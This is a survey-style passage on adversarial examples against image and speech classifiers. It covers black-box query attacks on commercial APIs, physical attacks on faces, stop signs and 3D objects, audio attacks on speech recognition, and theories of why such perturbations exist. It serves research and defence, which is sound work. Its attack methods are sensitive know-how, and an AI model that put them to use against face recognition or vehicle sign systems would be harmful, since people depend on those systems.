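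The directions of the gradients give better evidence. Durgule measured how closely successive gradients pointed the same way, on a scale from −1 to 1. At the first step, the average was 0.76 for one network and 0.20 for the other, even though their accuracy at that budget was nearly equal. So for this one small architecture, the steadiness of the gradient did not indicate how strong the defence was.

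### The leaderboard and the cost in accuracy

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses the usual perturbation budgets, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It also lists the best known estimate of each model's robust accuracy, since another attack may have reduced it further. Entry rules exclude defences that only hinder gradient-based attacks. By 2022, the leaderboard covered more than 120 defences.

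*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models from the leaderboard with that of ordinary models not trained on adversarial examples. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. The last two columns give the average gap in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to similar architecture |
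|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L_∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L_2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L_∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, L_∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 |

All 186 robust models were less accurate on unaltered images than both the best and the median ordinary model for the same dataset. The gap to the best model overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the two networks may differ in design as well as in training. The last column gives a fairer comparison, with an ordinary model of the same architecture, though Bunzel had to use a related architecture for about half of the models. In this comparison, two robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by 0.4 points each.

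Among the CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024 that Bunzel compared, the most robust at 8/255 has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. Both figures are well above those of Mądry and colleagues in 2017, even though the 2017 robust accuracy came from a weaker test.

A later model comes close to the top entry and gives up less clean accuracy. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached 95.76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 74.97% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, which could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The clean accuracy is higher than that of any model in Bunzel's table for that budget. They used a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how the patches relate, whereas most earlier record holders on CIFAR-10 had used convolutional networks. Transformers need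 a lot of data, so Wu and colleagues added synthetic images from a generative model. Longer training also helped, as the same architecture reached 72.17% robust accuracy with 2,000 passes through the data and 74.97% with 10,000.

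## 2016–2026: attacks without the model's gradients, on physical objects and on speech

Gradient attacks on image networks usually assume that the attacker has the model's weights and can set the exact value of every input pixel. But companies that sell image recognition over the internet keep their weights secret, and an attacker trying to fool a car's camera can control the pixels only indirectly, by changing the scene in front of it. From 2016 onwards, researchers found ways to attack without one or both of these advantages, and extended the attacks to sound.

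### Training a substitute model

An attacker who lacks a model's weights can train another model, make adversarial examples against it, and rely on them to transfer to the target, as Biggio and colleagues did with PDF detectors. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to image classifiers on remote servers. The attacker starts with only a few images and sees only the predicted label for each query.

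1. Collect a small set of images, such as ten of each digit, and query the target for their labels.
2. Train a substitute network on the labelled images.
3. From each image x with label y, make a new image x + λ sign(∇ₓF_y(x)), where F_y is the probability that the substitute gives to y and λ is a step size, usually 0.1.
4. Query the target for the labels of the new images, add them to the set, and train the substitute again.

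Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. Step 3 moves the images in directions that change the substitute's output quickly, on the theory that the attacker needs more labels there. When Papernot and colleagues made new images by adding random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

They tested the attack on three commercial services that train a classifier on a customer's data. They uploaded MNIST to each service and attacked the resulting models with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3.

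| Service | Substitute | Queries | Adversarial examples misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | Neural network | 6,400 | 78.7% |
| Amazon | Linear (logistic regression) | 800 | 96.2% |
| Google | Linear (logistic regression) | 800 | 88.9% |

The MetaMind substitute in the table started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. It classified only 67% of MNIST test digits correctly, which shows that a substitute can be a poor classifier and still produce examples that transfer. Another substitute, which started from 150 MNIST test images, raised MetaMind's error rate on the adversarial examples to 84.2%. All three targets were easy, though, because they classified digits, the budget was the large one customary for MNIST, and Amazon's model was a logistic regression.

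A substitute model also gets around gradient masking. The fast gradient sign method failed against a network with defensive distillation but succeeded when Papernot and colleagues computed the gradients on an undistilled substitute. Adversarial training held up better. A network trained on one-step examples at ε = 0.3 misclassified only 1.3% of transferred examples at the same ε.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

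Transfer is less reliable when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. The other black-box route is to query the target itself while building the adversarial example. If the target returns a score for every class, the attacker can compute the loss and measure how it responds to a small change h in pixel i:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + heᵢ) − L(x − heᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ is 1 for pixel i and 0 for every other pixel. For the toy image (4, 1, 6) with label A, brightening the first pixel by 0.1 raises the loss to 0.1394, and darkening it by 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.1155. The estimated slope is 0.0239/0.2 = 0.12, which matches the first entry of the true gradient.

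Estimating a gradient this way takes two queries per pixel value. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated that a single gradient would need 536,406 queries for a network that classifies 299 × 299 colour images, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Their method therefore updates a small batch of pixel values at a time and prioritises the important ones.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once. They drew n random directions uᵢ, queried the target on both sides of the image along each, and averaged:

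g = (1/2nσ) Σᵢ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ,

where P is the probability of the class that the attacker wants and σ sets the distance. A direction that raises P counts positively in the average, and one that lowers it counts negatively. The attacker then runs projected gradient descent with the sign of g in place of the true gradient's sign.

The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on what the model returns. Ilyas and colleagues attacked an ImageNet network with randomly chosen target classes and an L_∞ budget of 0.05.

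| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Winning label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Winning label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

One image-moderation service charged $2.40 per thousand queries at the time. At that price, the median attack would cost about $28 if the attacker could see all the probabilities and about $6,500 if the attacker could see only the labels.

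In the two harder settings, the attacker cannot see the target class's probability unless that class is the top prediction. The search therefore starts from a real image of the target class and gradually moves it towards the original while keeping the target class as the top prediction. When even the probability is missing, the attacker adds random noise to the current image many times and counts how often the classifier still returns the target label. This count is a rough substitute for the probability, but each estimate takes many queries.

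Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2018) used labels differently in their Boundary Attack. The attacker starts with an image that the model misclassifies and takes random steps along the decision boundary, combined with small steps towards the original image. The attacker keeps each step only if the model still misclassifies the result. Lowd and Meek's spammer had similarly started from a message that the filter let through and removed its differences from the ideal spam.

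### Random search

An attacker who can see the model's scores does not need to estimate a gradient. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) repeatedly pick a random direction from a fixed set of perpendicular ones and use the scores to decide whether to add it to the image or subtract it. The method takes fewer than 20 lines of code.

Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, is also a random search. Its L_∞ version starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, which raise or lower every colour value in the image by the full ε. It then repeatedly picks a square at random and, for each colour, sets the perturbation in the whole square to +ε or −ε. It keeps the change if this reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

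*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) explains its use of squares by how convolutional networks process images. The first layer applies its weights to small square patches of the image, and a solid square completely covers more of these patches than any other shape with the same number of pixels. On one ImageNet network, squares of uniform sign needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 for scattered pixels with random signs.

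The table gives their results for untargeted attacks on ImageNet at ε = 0.05, with query counts for successful attacks only. Bandits is an earlier attack that estimates gradients.

| Network | Bandits: median queries | Square Attack: median queries | Square Attack: average queries | Square Attack: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 218 | 24 | 197 | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 136 | 11 | 73 | 0.0% |
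| VGG-16 | 36 | 1 | 31 | 0.0% |

A median of 1 means the initial stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half the images. Ilyas and colleagues' figure of 11,550 queries is also for Inception v3 at the same budget, but their attacks were targeted. Targeted attacks are harder, which explains much of the difference, since Bandits also needed only a few hundred queries for untargeted attacks.

Random search can expose gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues trained a robust MNIST network against L_∞ perturbations, and Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it under an L_2 budget of 2.5. Projected gradient descent from 100 random starting points left the network with 36% accuracy, while a single run of Square Attack left it with 2.4%.

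*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) combines both routes by generating adversarial examples from 20 substitute models and using a few queries to adjust them to the target. Against Google's commercial image-labelling service, with an L_∞ budget of 12 out of 255, the attack succeeded on 91 of 100 images with an average of 2.9 queries. The criterion was lenient because any change in the top label counted as a success. The service gives each image several labels, some of them very general, so a switch from "dog" to "mammal" would have counted.

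### Surviving the printer and the camera

Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that a printed adversarial image can still fool a network when someone photographs it straight on with a phone. Many perturbations fail if the angle, distance or lighting changes, and printing also distorts them. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues found that fooling a face recognizer digitally required changing the pixels of a face by an average of 1.7 brightness levels, while printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels.

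Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, included these distortions in the search. Their method, expectation over transformation, later helped to break defences that transform images at random. The attacker chooses a range of transformations τ, such as rotations and changes of brightness, and looks for the altered image x′ that solves

maximize E[ log P_t(τ(x′)) − λ‖τ(x′) − τ(x)‖₂ ],

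where P_t is the probability of the target class t and E is the average over random transformations. The second term keeps the altered image close to the original after both have gone through the same transformation. Athalye and colleagues measured this distance in a colour space designed so that equal distances look roughly equally large to people. At every step, the attacker draws new transformations and follows the average gradient.

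The toy classifier shows why this takes a larger perturbation. Adding (1.1, 0, −1.1) to the image (4, 1, 6) is barely enough to change the answer from A to B. If a faded print halves every change, the third pixel again exceeds the first, by 0.9, and the answer returns to A. A perturbation of (2.1, 0, −2.1) changes the answer to B both at full strength and when halved.

For solid objects, the transformation renders a coloured surface from some viewpoint, and the attacker alters the surface pattern. Athalye and colleagues made a 3D-printed turtle and a baseball, designed to make an ImageNet network label them "rifle" and "espresso" respectively. They took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. The network gave the chosen label in 82% of the turtle photographs and 59% of the baseball photographs, and the correct label in 2% and 10%. Many of the other mistakes were related to the target,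 such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle. The method does not guarantee success under conditions outside the chosen range.

### Glasses, stop signs and patches

Sharif and colleagues confined their perturbation to the frames of a pair of glasses, which covered about 6.5% of the face image. They searched for one pattern that worked on many photographs of the same wearer, and penalised abrupt colour changes, which cameras blur, and colours the printer could not reproduce. A printed pattern cost about $0.22.

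Three of the researchers wore the frames in front of two face-recognition networks whose weights they knew. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without exterior windows, with neutral expressions. The networks failed to recognize them in 80% to 100% of the photographs, depending on the wearer and the network. One wearer, whom one network had learned to recognize in glasses, needed larger frames. Impersonating a randomly chosen person worked in 16% to 100% of the photographs. When Sharif and colleagues counted only matches above a minimum confidence, the success rates of the two weakest impersonations fell from 16% to zero, but the two at 100% did not change.

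In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a network read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They first computed a perturbation for the whole sign, using an L_1 penalty to concentrate the changes where the network is most sensitive. They then designed stickers for those areas. Their search averaged over both real photographs of signs and artificial transformations, because simulations may miss some physical effects.

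In stationary tests from 5 to 40 feet away, the attack succeeded at all 15 combinations of distance and angle. In a drive-by test, a phone on a car filmed the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and the network misclassified the sign as the speed limit in 84.8% of the sampled frames. But the researchers had full access to the network, which could recognize only 17 kinds of sign, and they cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With partly random cropping, the average success rate fell to 70%.

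A self-driving car has to locate a sign before classifying it. Lu and colleagues replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the stickers did not fool networks that both locate and classify objects. Eykholt and colleagues then extended their method to one such detector, YOLO.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a sticker whose design does not depend on the object or the scene. They optimized its average effect over random images, positions, sizes and rotations, without limiting how much the covered pixels could change. In one test, a network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed the sticker next to the banana, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch worked much better than a picture of a real toaster of the same size.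 Brown and colleagues suggest that a classifier which must give one label per image learns to pick the most prominent item, and that the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. They also tried a patch on a commercial phone app whose model they had not trained against, but it worked only when it filled a large part of the picture.

Anyone can see these alterations. Sharif and colleagues wanted the glasses to look like something a person might wear, and Eykholt and colleagues called their stickers "visible, but inconspicuous" because drivers are used to graffiti. Brown and colleagues went further, arguing that attackers may not care about visibility, since many systems run without a person checking each input. By the end of 2017, researchers attacking physical objects had dropped the claim of imperceptibility that was used to justify small L_p balls. The network's answer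 still counted as wrong because a person would read the stickered sign as a stop sign.

Some later attacks tried to hide the change again. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker that goes on the camera, so the attacker does not have to touch the objects it photographs. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) returns to road signs, with plain black or white stickers in the same place on every sign, so the attacker does not have to design a new pattern for each.

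Success against a research model is weak evidence that an attack will work on a production car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports the first large-scale test of published attacks on commercial traffic-sign systems. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier papers had suggested. A likely reason is that commercial systems commonly store the locations of signs they have detected. To hide a sign from such a system, an attacker has to prevent detection throughout the car's approach, so a high success rate per frame may not be enough.

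### From pixels to sound

After images, speech was among the first kinds of data that researchers attacked, and adapting the methods was comparatively easy. A digital recording is a list of numbers, thousands per second, that give the height of the sound wave at successive instants. As with pixels, an attacker can change each number slightly and still have a playable recording. Speech-recognition networks are also differentiable, so the attacker can compute a gradient with respect to the recording and use it to choose the changes.

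A speech-to-text system outputs a sentence, which is more complicated than a classifier's choice among k classes. The best earlier targeted attack could only produce phrases that sounded similar to the original. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, a neural network that transcribes speech, without this restriction. They could make it transcribe music as speech, or speech as silence.

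They measured the perturbation by its loudness relative to the recording, in decibels:

dB_x(δ) = 20 log₁₀(maxᵢ|δᵢ|) − 20 log₁₀(maxᵢ|xᵢ|).

If the recording peaks at 10,000 and the perturbation at 100, the result is 40 − 80 = −40 dB. For a given recording, this measure ranks perturbations in the same order as the L_∞ norm, since both depend only on the largest change.

In the same month, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, attacked a speech classifier without knowing its design or weights. They altered only the least significant bits of some of the audio samples in each clip and got the label they wanted 87% of the time. These changes did not affect what 89% of listeners heard.

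Peak loudness is a crude guide to what people notice, because a loud sound can hide a quieter one at a nearby frequency. MP3 encoders use this effect, called auditory masking, to leave out sounds that listeners would not hear. Schönherr and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the same kind of hearing thresholds to decide where to put the perturbation. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, also used masking. Their attack produced the chosen sentence every time, and a study with listeners confirmed that the changes were effectively imperceptible.

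A distance based on masking counts only the part of a perturbation above the hearing threshold. Suppose the recording masks anything below 40 dB at one frequency and anything below 10 dB at another. A perturbation of 35 dB at the first frequency adds nothing to the distance, while one of 15 dB at the second exceeds the threshold by 5 dB. The distance therefore depends on the recording as well as the perturbation. The same noise may be inaudible under music but obvious in a pause, even though its L_p norm is the same in both cases.

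These recordings went straight into the recognizer as files. A loudspeaker, a room's echoes and a microphone distort sound much as a printer and a camera distort an image, and the remedy is similar. Qin and colleagues made perturbations that survived simulated rooms. *Imperio* (2019) reports attacks that worked in real rooms from several metres away, even when the microphone picked up only reflected sound. Perturbations optimized over simulated rooms were more robust than those based on measurements of a real one, so the attacker did not need to know where the recording would play.

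## 2014–2026: explanations of why the perturbations exist

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation is that many tiny pixel changes that line up with a network's weights add up to a large change in its scores. Researchers have since proposed several other explanations, none of them generally accepted, based on how networks are trained, the geometry of high-dimensional space, the data, or how networks store what they learn.

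### A tilted decision boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that extra pixels give the attacker no relative advantage. To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s of MNIST from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear SVM at each size. The L_2 norm of the perturbation that fooled the classifier on 99% of test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the image's width, and the perturbation looked about equally strong at both sizes.

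They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The SVM learned to ignore the left half, so an attacker could change its answer only by turning the right half grey, which would make the image ambiguous to a person too.

Their own explanation starts from the fact that natural images occupy a thin slice of the space of possible images. Training determines where the decision boundary crosses that slice but may barely constrain the boundary's angle. Suppose that class A lies at x₁ = −1 and class B at x₁ = 1, and that x₂ stays within 0.01 of zero. The boundary x₁ = 0 separates the classes, and an attacker must move an input by 1 to reach it. The tilted boundary x₁ + 50x₂ = 0 classifies all these inputs the same way, because 50x₂ never exceeds 0.5 in magnitude. But it passes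 within 0.02 of the point (−1, 0), and an attacker can reach it from there almost entirely by changing x₂.

Tanay and Griffin measured tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and those of a classifier that picks the class whose average image is nearer. On MNIST, a heavy penalty on large weights kept the angle to 5% of a right angle. With the lightest penalty, it reached 92%, and the perturbations became faint and noise-like, as they are for deep networks. Test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty, so the strongest adversarial examples were associated with overfitting.

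They could only hypothesize that the same thing happens in deep networks. Even for linear classifiers, the penalty prevented tilting only when applied to raw pixel values. When they rescaled each pixel by how much it varies first, the SVM became slightly more accurate but tilted by 95% of a right angle. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

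### Rare errors that lie near every point

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found adversarial examples that lie on the data manifold. Tilting alone doesn't account for these, because it would produce adversarial examples off the manifold, in directions where natural inputs hardly vary. Their inputs were points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network had to tell which sphere a point came from. After training on 50 million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. But projected gradient descent along the surface of the inner sphere found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

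In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. A cap that covers just 1% of the surface therefore extends almost to the equator, which puts it near most other points. A cap is also the shape that keeps errors as far as possible from everything else. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

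Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives 0.21. Making errors 10,000 times rarer only doubles the distance. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distances were close to this limit.

The limit does not apply to a model that makes no errors. With unlimited training data, a network whose units square their inputs learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. When trained on a million points, it still made no mistakes on random tests but had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a different method gives a near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

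### Theorems about every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that covers even perfect classifiers. The possible images form a cube, since each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and draw a random image from that class. With a probability of at least

1 − U exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

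the classifier either gets the image wrong already or can be fooled by an L_2 perturbation of at most ε. (The exponent includes a later correction to the published theorem.) U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube, and it equals 1 if the class is spread evenly. The proof uses the fact that the images assigned to other classes fill at least half of the cube. In high dimensions, the points within a short distance of any set that large fill almost all of it.

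For an evenly spread class and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3%, although opposite corners of the CIFAR-10 cube are 55 apart. But if the pixel values of a class stay within half of their range, the class fills at most 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the cube. U is then at least 2³⁰⁷², and the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the typical distance of 23 between two random points in the cube. The formula is also weak for the L_∞ norm, where a budget of 8/255 gives a negative probability even for an evenly spread class. Shafahi and colleagues themselves argued that the main cause of vulnerability is the distribution of the data, rather than its dimension.

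Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested whether real image classes are spread widely enough. They drew a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most, and wrote its volume as e^(−λn). The theorem is informative only if the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds about λ/π. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ was 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96, which puts this threshold at 0.25 and 0.93. Typical attacks needed mean squared changes of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. The volumes are rough, because the team had too few images and added dozens of flipped, rotated or filtered copies of each photograph, but λ would have to be more than a thousand times too large to account for the gap.

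Natural images therefore fall outside the theorem, and robust classifiers for them may be possible. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Pal, Sulam and Vidal that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a tiny volume. If the classes are also far enough apart, one does exist. Nobody knows whether classes of natural images are far enough apart.

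In practice, larger images were still easier to attack. The team trained 192 networks on the same pictures at widths from 64 to 400 pixels. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change that fooled 90% of correctly classified images fell about sixfold from the smallest size to the largest for food photographs, and more than twentyfold for AI-generated pictures. Pixels changed less on average, but the total L_2 length of the perturbations did not fall, because the largest images have 39 times as many pixel values as the smallest. For the food photographs, it more than doubled.

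This differs from the result on enlarged MNIST digits, where the relative strength of the perturbation barely changed. That experiment used linear classifiers and stretched versions of small images, while the later one used deep networks and images with real detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from geometry, the data or the design of the networks. Daniely and Mehalel proved that convolutional networks can be vulnerable before any training, so the design may well matter.

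### Features that people do not see

In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks respond to small perturbations because small patterns really do predict the label. They call such a pattern a non-robust feature if it predicts the label in ordinary images but stops doing so after an attacker makes the worst permitted change. For example, a faint texture might separate cats from dogs in a dataset, and training only for accuracy does not favor the shape of the ears over that texture.

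To test this, they gave each CIFAR-10 training image a random target label and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network chose that label. They then recorded the target as the correct answer. To a person, the resulting set looks mislabelled, with dogs called cats, for example. A new network trained only on this set still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. In a stricter version, each class always received the same wrong label, so the visible content pointed consistently to the wrong answer. A network trained on this version still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly. It must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds in unaltered photographs. If networks trained on similar data learn the same non-robust features, that would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between them.

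The journal *Distill* published a set of replies. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer and from which a new network learned nothing useful about ordinary images, so some adversarial examples are just bugs. The original team agreed, but replied that its thesis required only some of them to be features. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from unaltered images that another network has mislabelled. On this reading, the wrong labels carry information the first network learned, and the original team's result reveals less about the images themselves.

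### Accuracy against robustness

If non-robust features help a network to be accurate, a network that stops using them should become less accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues showed in 2018, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, that this loss can be unavoidable. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p, and many weak features each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

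Suppose p is 0.95, η is 0.03 and there are 10,000 weak features. Each weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time, but their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an L_∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature from a mean of 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes a classifier that uses their average wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Any classifier with an error rate of δ on unaltered inputs has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), so a classifier with 99% accuracy here can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

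On the two spheres, by contrast, a classifier can become much more robust only by becoming more accurate. The data explain the difference, since a perfect classifier for the spheres can keep its boundary well away from both. The accuracy gaps that Bunzel measured on real images fit the example of Tsipras and colleagues, but they could also come from imperfect training methods. People recognize photographs accurately and are not fooled by these perturbations, which suggests that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is much milder for photographs than in that example.

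### Overlapping directions inside a network

Networks appear to represent many properties of an input as directions in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 500 outputs can have at most 500 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network represents more properties than that, some directions must overlap. Interpretability researchers call this superposition. The overlap does little harm on natural inputs, which activate few properties at a time, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 50 directions each overlap a target direction by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 raises the target's value by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

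Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks packed in more of them and became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the packing. In ResNet18, an ImageNet network, they could test only whether robustness reduces superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. They acknowledge that this cannot show how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition. They also reinterpret the experiment with mislabelled images. In their view, the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that the first network uses, and the second network learns from these combinations.

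Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best attack on small networks using only the overlaps between feature directions. Projected gradient descent found perturbations in almost the same direction as the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Attack transfer between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks into the same arrangement of feature directions.

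The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. In a vision transformer that had to represent the ten CIFAR-10 classes with only two numbers, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the scores of uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation dropped to 0.16. The two-number network classified only 59% of ordinary images correctly, so the explanation worked best for a poor classifier. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but may not be necessary.

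*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this account to non-robust features. Elimadi gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 that were 30 times weaker. Adversarial training made the network drop all 70 weak features and no strong ones at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. However, "non-robust" only means weak in this experiment, and the network reconstructs its input instead of classifying it.

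### The images a network accepts

In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli proposed in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that networks assign far too much of the space of images to each class. They study the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, which they call the class's perceptual manifold. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence in that class passes 90%.

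They measure the dimension of this set in two ways. The first is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. It equals k if k directions have equal variance and the rest have none. The second compares the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, and underestimates large dimensions. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions in all.

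| Images of one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

If a class extends in nearly every direction, any image should be close to it. In a toy model where the class is an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072. Across 18 real networks, those with lower-dimensional classes tended to have higher robust accuracy, and random noise tended to be farther from their classes. In the most robust networks, samples from a few classes with especially low dimensions look like horses, dogs or deer.

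The measurements on real networks are correlations, and only the toy model supports the claim that high dimension causes vulnerability. Nobody lowered a network's dimension directly and then tested its robustness, and adversarial training could both lower the dimension and increase robustness. The sampling method may also create part of the correlation. Noise needs only a slight change before an ordinary network confidently classifies it as a cat, so the network's samples remain almost as varied as the original noise. A robust network requires larger changes, which can make the samples more alike and so lower their measured dimension.

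### Predictions for small and discrete inputs

Gilmer and colleagues expected adversarial examples to be a high-dimensional phenomenon. When they repeated the spheres experiment with 10 to 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors below 100 dimensions, though they note that some may have gone undetected. Shafahi and colleagues address the related suspicion that MNIST is easier to defend than CIFAR-10 because its images are smaller. They describe a class of images for which dimension and robustness have no fundamental link, so by their account small inputs are not necessarily safe.

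Salvatore and colleagues expect the same problem in text. They think it likely that, for any given next word or word fragment, exponentially many gibberish sequences would lead a language model to predict it with high probability, but they did not test this.

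## 2018–2026: whether the L_p ball captures what an image means

The L_p ball is supposed to contain only altered images that still show the same thing as the original. A ball that is too small leaves out images that a person would label the same way, and an attacker can use them against a network that passes the test. A ball that is too large includes images that a person would label differently, so the test penalizes the network for labeling them correctly. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argued in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that the usual norms and thresholds have both problems.

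### Similar pictures with distant pixels

Shifting an image one pixel to the right preserves its content but gives every pixel its left neighbour's value. A row containing a white stripe, (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0). Two pixels have changed by 1, the full range from black to white. Sharif and colleagues measured this effect on two CIFAR-10 photographs that still looked much the same after a small shift and rotation. Each transformed photograph was at least 15.8 from its original in L_2, more than 30 times the usual budget of 0.5, and at least 0.87 in L_∞, compared with a budget of 0.031.

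Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used such changes as an attack. The attacker chooses only three numbers: an angle of up to 30°, and a horizontal and a vertical shift of up to about a tenth of the image's width. The attacker can therefore try every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 775 in all. The table gives the accuracy that remains after the attack.

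| Network | Unaltered images | One random change | Worst of 10 random changes | Worst of all 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L_∞ adversarial training | 98.7% | 88.0% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
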